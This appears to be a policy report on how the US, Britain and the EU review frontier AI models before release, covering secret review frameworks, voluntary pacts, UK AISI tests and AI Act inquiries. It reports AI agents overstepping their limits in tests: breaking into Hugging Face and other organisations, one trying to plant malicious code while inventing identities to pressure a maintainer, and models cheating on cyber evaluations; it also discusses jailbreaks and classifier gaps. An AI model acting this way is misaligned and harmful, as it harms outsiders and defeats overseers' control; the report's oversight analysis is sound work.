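Politico published the draft the next day. It would have given the government 90 days with a covered model, three times as long as the signed order allows, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports that the draft was already largely voluntary and disclaimed a licence requirement in the same words as the signed order.

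Accounts of the cancellation differ. Gizmodo relays a report that Trump was unhappy because the companies were sending lower-level executives instead of their chief executives. A consultant quoted by PPC Land blames objections from industry and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. The second explanation fits better with later events. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Trump approved the order on the evening of 1 June because he felt enough companies supported a 30-day window. He signed it the next day without a ceremony.

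A shorter window delays companies less but limits what testers can do. Thirty days is probably enough for standard tests and some red-teaming, but not for repeated rounds of attacks and repairs like UK AISI's work with OpenAI, which took months.

### Thirteen days of limited access to GPT-5.6

Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI told the government about its plans and the models' capabilities. The White House then asked the company to delay a broad release, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI released the models only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

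It is unclear how much control officials had over the list of partners. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence company RANE, describes the partners as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, which does not mean officials could reject any of them.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, ending a restriction that had lasted 13 days. Neither side seems to have said publicly what officials checked in that time, whether they found a problem or whether OpenAI changed anything. Without that information, it is impossible to tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

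The request also went beyond the review described in the order, which gives the government access to a model before trusted partners receive it but contains nothing about withholding the model from the public afterwards. The framework for that review was still more than a month from completion. Officials could still ask for a delay, and OpenAI was not legally required to agree, but the company had just seen the Commerce Department take Anthropic's models off the market.

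According to RANE, OpenAI objected to making such government involvement "the long-term default" but considered it the best way to reach a wider release. Sacks, who had supported the government's case against Fable 5, was also critical, writing that the country had chosen a pro-innovation strategy for the AI race and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril".

### Later models

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Google does not seem to have reported a delay. This looks closer to what the order describes than the treatment of GPT-5.6 did, although Google's testing agreement with CAISI could also explain the early access.

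Neither the administration nor any developer seems to have named a model that went through the finished framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, apparently without another public request for a limited launch. The government may have reviewed these models privately. A developer could also have given CAISI access under a testing agreement without entering the NSA's review, and outsiders could not easily tell which had happened.

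OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in late September over its own safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

### What the August framework contains

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, White House staff met companies to go through the framework. Those companies reportedly included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources also mentioned various smaller companies.

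Most of what is known about the contents comes from people briefed at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account. A covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" could include biology, which the order's own tests do not cover. However, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the framework as a way to vet cybersecurity risks.

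Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant to what the public will receive, but it leaves less time for major repairs. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, keep them in high-security environments and log who uses them.

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, takes this to mean that a developer might have to restrict its own staff's use of the model while the government examines it. That would be a major change, because developers use unreleased models for their own work, and an unreleased OpenAI model was involved when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But the sentence could also refer to government employees, which fits the order's text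 better because the order asks for protection against insiders when the government has a model.

The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend, because nobody can recall them after release. The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it should restrict open models once they are released. The administration has a practical reason for excluding them, since many of the strongest come from Chinese companies that have little interest in helping Washington. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A voluntary review would therefore miss Chinese models, but that is no reason to exclude an American open-weight model whose developer would welcome a test.

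### What is classified and what is merely unpublished

The order classifies the testing process, but it does not classify the framework. The administration has kept both from the public.

| Part of the review | Does the order classify it? | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of cyber capability | Yes | Only that they exist and roughly what they measure |
| Threshold for a covered model | Yes, as part of the testing process | Nothing about the level |
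| Results for a particular model | Not separately; officials may share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No results from the finished review |
| Framework for access and security | No | Leaked descriptions |
| List of trusted partners | No | No official list |

The White House official gave Axios little explanation for withholding the framework, saying that the fact that documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order does not require publication, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* points out, so the administration is within its rights. Parts of the framework may also be sensitive. For instance, a description of where the government stores unreleased models could help someone steal one.

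That doesn't justify withholding the whole document. Officials could publish the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review and how a company can dispute a decision, while keeping the security details private. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The secrecy also affects allies. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

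*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. The next day, CBS News found that it was still unpublished. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

### The complaints of smaller developers

Companies that the White House did not invite in August could not find out what the framework contained. Nolan cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that only a handful of companies attended, while Forlini's sources remembered a larger number. Both accounts could be right, because the White House held more than one meeting. Either way, the three companies with the strongest models had commented on a draft before most of their competitors knew what was in it.

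The exemption for open-weight developers spares them a possible 30-day delay, which should help them catch up with the leaders. But some fear that customers will come to see reviewed models as "government-approved" and avoid the others. A bank or hospital might well prefer a model that the NSA has examined, even if the review found only that the model was good at hacking. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were not sure whether they could submit a model at all.

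The first complaint is stronger than the second, because advance knowledge of the rules is an advantage. A company that knows roughly what officials want can plan its tests and launch date around the review, while a smaller rival approaching the threshold may have to change its schedule at the last minute. Publishing the unclassified rules would remove most of that advantage with few drawbacks. On the second complaint, no published evidence shows that customers have switched because of the review, and the government has not created an official seal of approval.

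### The voluntary pact of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed without having announced such an agreement.

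The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work, and form a board committee to study the findings. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends). They should also stop models from hacking into other systems on their own, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

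This danger differs from the one in the June order, which is mainly about the cyber capabilities a model could give its users. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, had made developers' control of their own models a more urgent concern. As publicly described, the pact does not require developers to give the government access to a model before release.

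Trump called the pact "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, though the order asks the NSA to do just that. The text says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

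On 3 December, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the pact's four main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

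The deadlines make the pact easier to check, because a company will either have named an auditor by the new year or not. Their order seems odd, though, because the companies will apparently choose auditors before settling the standards for their controls, whereas a financial auditor checks accounts against established rules. The companies will also choose who judges them, so the audits' value will depend heavily on how independent the auditors are and how much they publish.

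### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has, in effect, a licensing system for frontier models, under which a company needs permission before it may sell one. He first made the case in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to it in an October article for Lawfare.

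Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But he thinks the export order against Anthropic, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. After the order against Anthropic, every later request carries an implicit threat. The phrase "green light" in the July report supports him, since a company free to launch does not need one.

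People who usually disagree with Conner's think tank hold a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order in June as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than President Biden's approach.

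The order's text seems to contradict them, since Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House described the order as a way for developers to share models voluntarily, and Trump promised in September to "never stifle" AI's growth. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), written the day after the signing, called the order "light-touch".

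The clause only prevents officials from using that section of the order as the basis for a licence. They can still use other laws, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers, which would include the Commerce Department's export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The directive of 12 June therefore did not contradict the order's wording, even though the order had disclaimed licensing ten days earlier.

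Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory licence without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so. This limit protects companies from a formal requirement much better than from an informal request. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, the government had issued no order for a judge to review.

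The licensing argument describes June and early July 2026 well. Within about two weeks, the government stopped the release of one company's leading models and delayed another's, and in both cases the public got the models only after officials agreed. There is much less evidence for the argument since then. Developers have kept releasing stronger models, and the government does not seem to have publicly blocked any of them. The clearest test would be how the government responded if a developer launched a covered model without offering it for review. If it did nothing, the review would look voluntary, but no such case is publicly known.

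The pressure also differs between developers. For Anthropic, giving the government pre-release access is close to a condition of staying on the market, because the export controls could return if it breaks its June commitments. OpenAI and Google face no comparable public threat, although they know what happened to Anthropic.

"Licensing" may be too generous a word for the current arrangement, which can delay a model without giving the developer any of the protections of an ordinary licensing system. Such a system has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and usually a way to appeal, and a company that meets the criteria can expect a licence. Axios' *AI+ Government* used a more accurate term for the administration's case-by-case interventions, calling them a "shadow AI policy".

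Conner worries that a president could use this discretion to favour a political ally or a company in which his family has invested. He gives no example of such favouritism, but the review's secrecy would make it hard to detect. He accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

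Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants to put oversight in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". That would reverse the June order's choice of the NSA. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's expertise and have to keep some test questions secret, but it could publish its criteria and explain its decisions. Developers would then know what they had to do to release a model, and could challenge a refusal.

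## The British and European arrangements

UK AISI has tested several of the American models that developers or the US government restricted in 2026, although no British law entitles it to access them. The European Union can fine developers that break its AI Act, but its first inquiries under the Act, into OpenAI and Anthropic, had not gone beyond written questions by early December 2026.

### How UK AISI gets access

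Major developers give UK AISI access to their models under voluntary agreements, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. UK AISI started testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24, at least six months before its American counterpart announced its first agreements.

UK AISI describes these agreements only briefly on its blog. In September 2025 it wrote of "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI. That December it expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum. On 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI, it announced a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on society's resilience to AI. A separate agreement from April 2024 also allows the British and American institutes to share access to models with each other.

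In return, developers get experts to attack their safeguards. UK AISI spent months of 2025 trying to break Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological safeguards, and by July 2026 it was also attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use on their own systems. In a 2024 account of its early work, UK AISI argued that state evaluators can also draw on national security information, which a private testing firm would struggle to get.

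The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that this work helps companies make "risk‑aware deployment decisions", so companies still decide whether to release their models. UK AISI could not stop a developer that disliked a finding from ignoring it or from no longer sending models.

### Tests of Mythos and GPT-5.6

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer version. By July 2026 it also had Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute can switch off developers' cyber classifiers because it is a "trusted testing partner", and it did so in these tests.

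The July tests took place after the US government lifted its restrictions on both models. UK AISI does not seem to have said whether it had access to either model before launch, or whether it lost access to Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic switched Mythos 5 off for everyone that month, so UK AISI probably lost any access it had.

The July tests also went wrong. UK AISI put seven models through simulated attacks in 122 runs and gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems. They found that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

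In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no evidence of real harm, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not finish the exercise within the rules. This doesn't fully explain its behaviour, because in other runs it had the instructions it needed and still went beyond them. UK AISI could not say how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

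The incident showed that testing models without their safeguards can put outsiders at risk. UK AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a test. It had accepted the risk of open internet access and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

### What UK AISI has found

UK AISI measures cyber ability partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

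AISI's May 2026 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The revision raised the implied annual growth from slightly less than threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

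It is hard to say by how much, because the test is almost too easy for the models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. UK AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what the newest models can do.

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without announcing a new one, and a test of an early version may be out of date by the time of release.

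In July 2026, UK AISI found that models cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill being tested. The same month, it estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If that is right, restricting a closed model may give defenders only a few months before anyone can download something similar.

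There are fewer recent numbers for biology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that AI systems could be up to 90% more effective than human experts at troubleshooting experiments, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. But the 2025 laboratory trial with novices suggests that good advice alone is not enough for most beginners.

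On 26 October 2026, UK AISI published two biology posts about more specialised systems. One reports that removing data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. The other examines whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will offer less protection.

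The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours. UK AISI makes clear that the 40-fold increase in the same *Trends Report* applied only to biological misuse. The institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in spring 2026 took six hours, which is in the same range.

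Hours of expert work may become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once the search for jailbreaks is automated, an attacker's costs depend more on computing power and on how quickly the developer bans suspicious accounts.

UK AISI publishes far more than CAISI, including its own mistakes, but it still chooses what to disclose. By late October 2026, its blog listed evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but no separate capability evaluation of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6. Outsiders learned that it had tested those two models together mainly because the tests went wrong.

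### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the serious risks they pose, and protect them against theft. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

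The act gives little detail on how to do this, so a code of practice supplies it. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the act. The code calls on signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how such a framework works (METR, 2025). The developer compares the risks it has found with a set of risk tiers, checks how well its safeguards reduce those risks, and allows for uncertainty. It goes ahead with development or release only if it considers the risk acceptable. The developer makes this decision, though independent assessors may inform it.

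Most leading developers already had rules of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, including all five that have testing agreements with CAISI. The main change is that a European regulator can now review a company's risk assessment and penalise the company if the assessment is inadequate.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

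Signatories of the code send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks and safeguards, but they do not need its approval to release the model. The Commission can still order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model after release. A developer would probably prefer to settle a serious disagreement before launch, so this power may affect releases even if the Commission never uses it.

### The first inquiries and the research exemption

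The Commission's first test of these powers concerns the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's model gained access to three organisations.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies.

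On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

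The main legal obstacle is that the act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that both incidents fall within this exemption because they happened during tests. The Commission's likely answer, according to Bloomberg's sources, is that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

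The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. This limit might help the Commission, because an agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world. But the companies could reply that the limit is meant for deliberate trials outside the laboratory. Anthropic says that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, and that a configuration error had connected it.

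The Commission's argument is probably weaker for an unreleased model, such as the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face, than for a model already on sale, whose developer's duty to assess its risks had clearly begun. If a court read the exemption broadly, the AI Office would have little power over a model during the months when its developer tests it without safeguards. EU lawmakers might then have to amend the act, because the British incident suggests that this period can be dangerous too.

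Some governments have also sought voluntary promises from developers. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to a November report in The Next Web. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

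### Britain, the European Union and the United States compared

| | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary agreements, no penalties | Binding duties, fines and market restrictions | Voluntary testing, but binding export controls |
| Timing | Before and after release | Duties apply around release, and the Commission can act afterwards | Before and after release; up to 30 days before trusted partners under the June order |
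| Publication | Regular reports, chosen by UK AISI | Some enforcement steps, but apparently no model evaluations yet | Few test results, and an unpublished review framework |
| Foreign developers | Only if they agree, or publish their weights | Any developer that offers a covered model in the EU | Only if they agree or publish their weights; export controls mainly reach models hosted in the US |

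The European law gives developers more protection than the American export order did. Lutnick's letters offered Anthropic no hearing or appeal, whereas a company can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's Court of Justice. That protection takes time, and the Commission was still reading replies more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market within about a day of Amazon's call. To stop a dangerous jailbreak from spreading, a regulator would need to act much faster than the Commission has so far.

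The British arrangement has worked better than the European one for learning about models before release. UK AISI has had access to unreleased models, found weaknesses in their safeguards and published some of what it learned. The AI Office could eventually do similar work, and developers could not simply refuse, but a company under investigation may share only what the law requires.

Britain and the EU both depend on US government decisions for access to American models. An order like the one of 12 June could cut off British testers and European customers at the same time, whatever agreements UK AISI had signed. The Commission can keep an American model off the European market, but it cannot make the US government allow companies to offer one there.

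## How outsiders can check the agreements and the safeguards

Outsiders need to check separately whether both sides kept their agreement, whether the government tested the model well, and whether the safeguards work. Even if a developer delivers a model on time, the testers can miss its main weakness, and if they find it, the developer may still never repair it.

| What to check | Best evidence | Who can see it |
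|---|---|---|
| Both sides kept the agreement | Its text, the dates when testers received each model, records of warnings | The developer and the Commerce Department |
| The government tested well | Test plans, hours of work, results, weaknesses that others found later | CAISI, the agencies it works with and, in part, the developer |
| The safeguards work | Results of attacks, false-positive rates, logs of blocked requests | Mostly the developer, although anyone can try out a public model |

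### Whether each side kept its promises

Outsiders cannot check whether a company is following a testing agreement whose text is secret. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 are public but contain few numbers, so the main evidence that the company has kept them is Lutnick's assurance that it has.

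A system card that describes a CAISI test is reasonable evidence that the developer gave CAISI access, but an omission proves little because no published term requires developers to mention CAISI.

Outsiders can check a test more easily when both the government and the developer publish accounts of it. UK AISI reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten of its 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October 2026, counts nine such runs out of 43 with its model Claude Mythos 5. The two counts are consistent if the tenth run used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model UK AISI had named. Outsiders can make this kind of comparison for hardly any of CAISI's tests of American models.

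### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, so the government would still have results that the public could not see.

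Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July. They found that its safeguards did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits. In November CAISI also published its draft on measuring uplift, but that draft describes methods rather than how a particular model performed.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June asking him to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify blocking the reports. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda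 and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had instructed it in the AI Action Plan to study them and publish "as appropriate".

CAISI has few resources for the work it still does. Its annual budget is $10 million, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, and NIST's count implies that it does about two evaluations a month. Even if CAISI spent nothing on standards, research or administration, it would have roughly $400,000 for each evaluation. That might pay for a small team for several months, though other agencies also contribute specialists.

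The centre has had no permanent director since Chris Fall resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, is also its acting director. The White House removed Fall's predecessor, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

Control has moved towards the White House. Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI around April, according to an account Reuters relayed in October. A White House official said the plan to move three senior CAISI officials there was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

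Critics fear political interference, and an informal arrangement makes it harder to detect because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. The reply that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and money is also a serious argument. A tester with few staff will miss things however independent it is, and a warning from an office the president ignores may have no effect.

The two views are compatible, and published reports would help to test both. UK AISI belongs to a government department and still publishes regular reports. If CAISI published comparable ones, outsiders could judge whether it had done better work with White House support or become more timid. Without them, the effect of even a larger budget would be hard to assess.

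### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On 7 August 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the rules of the government's pre-release review under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. It sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now decides which companies may release their products and which customers get them, without oversight by Congress or the public.

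The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director (headed by Cairncross), the White House science office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. Protect Democracy (2026) proposed a court order requiring them to finish searching for the records by 15 September and hand them over by 30 September, with an index justifying anything they withheld.

The two sides came to an agreement in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record:

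- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse
- documents identifying the "trusted partners" who get models early
- records of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and index, which cover 30 records totalling 60 pages. The government argued that it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

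The index shows that the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, and that the government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information. In August, a White House official had defended the secrecy by saying that even unclassified documents need not go to everyone. Officials may have classified all or part of the framework, but the letter, as Bot Mutiny describes it, doesn't explain the apparent change.

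Another 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists the companies had submitted. This suggests that officials approved partners and didn't just receive lists. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group, although the index does not name the model. The latest came well after the framework was finished, so officials were probably still clearing partners under it. However, no company has publicly named a model that went through the review.

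The government pointed to one record on legal authority, a draft executive order of 24 May that includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers. The government may have thought a voluntary programme needed no separate legal opinion. The index lists nothing described as terms for GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds as of 6 November, and none seems to have appeared by early December. A judge can read withheld records privately and order the release of any parts the law does not protect. The case for releasing at least the definition of a covered model looks fairly strong, because officials have already described the framework to several companies. A customer list is easier to defend as a commercial secret. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the coalition that called for publication in September included more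 than two dozen groups, among them Americans for Prosperity on the right and Public Citizen on the left.

### How to test a claim about a safeguard

Outsiders can learn more about safeguards than about agreements because they can use the product. To check a safeguard, however, they need a claim from the developer that is specific enough to be proved wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticises companies for not making structured, standardised claims about safety that others can verify or falsify. She is writing about loss of control of AI systems, which is especially hard to measure. Claims about misuse are easier to test, provided the developer says which attacks it tried, how often, and against which version.

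Bug bounties pay people who report a way past a safeguard, and they attract many kinds of attackers. If nobody succeeds, the reward may have been too small or the rules too narrow, so a developer should publish how many people took part, how long they spent trying and what counted as a success.

**Independent red-teaming** uses fewer but more skilled people, who often have better access. Readers need to know who chose the team, who paid it, whether it attacked the finished product, and whether the developer could stop it from publishing. Developers may ban the accounts of researchers without an agreement for attacks that a waiver allows CAISI's testers to make. They could exempt registered researchers from such bans.

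False positives are the easiest part to check from outside. Anyone with an account can send a fixed set of harmless questions, count the refusals and repeat the test each month, as SecureBio does in biology. The questions have to resemble the use the claim is about, and the tester should keep some of them private so that the developer can't adjust the classifier to allow them.

All these results apply only to the version of the safeguard that was tested. A developer can retrain a classifier overnight without changing the model's name, so every published result needs a date and a version. After a developer fixes a safeguard, testers should rerun the old attack, try variations of it, and measure false positives again. UK AISI could not do this properly with GPT-5.5's final safeguards because of a configuration problem.

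A safeguard also has to be switched on. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The company then raised its rating of the risk that its models would help with known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Red-teaming would not have revealed this gap unless the testers had happened to use the affected part of the system. A developer could look for such gaps by regularly sending a known forbidden request through every product and checking that the classifier blocks it.

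### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose a tester makes 300 attacks on a safeguard and none succeeds. If each attack has the same chance *p* of success, and no attack affects any other, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The highest success rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time comes from:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

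The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero.

When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate. Gray Swan's automated attacker got no useful answer to 100 harmful questions from Claude Fable 5.1, but that result alone was compatible with a success rate of up to about 3% on similar questions. To support a claim that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. The number of attempts therefore matters in judging Anthropic's claim that its retrained classifier stops over 99% of attacks using Amazon's technique.

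A low failure rate also offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If the safeguard fails 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker who can open ten accounts raises it back to 63%. Account checks and monitoring can therefore matter as much as a small improvement in the classifier.

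Repeated attempts in a real attack are not independent. Someone whose request fails will change the wording, split the task or copy a method from the internet, so a later attempt may have a much better chance than the first. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, all four people who got answers to every question did so in the last two of its seven days. If successes had been equally likely on each day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Participants probably needed the earlier days to learn and work through the questions.

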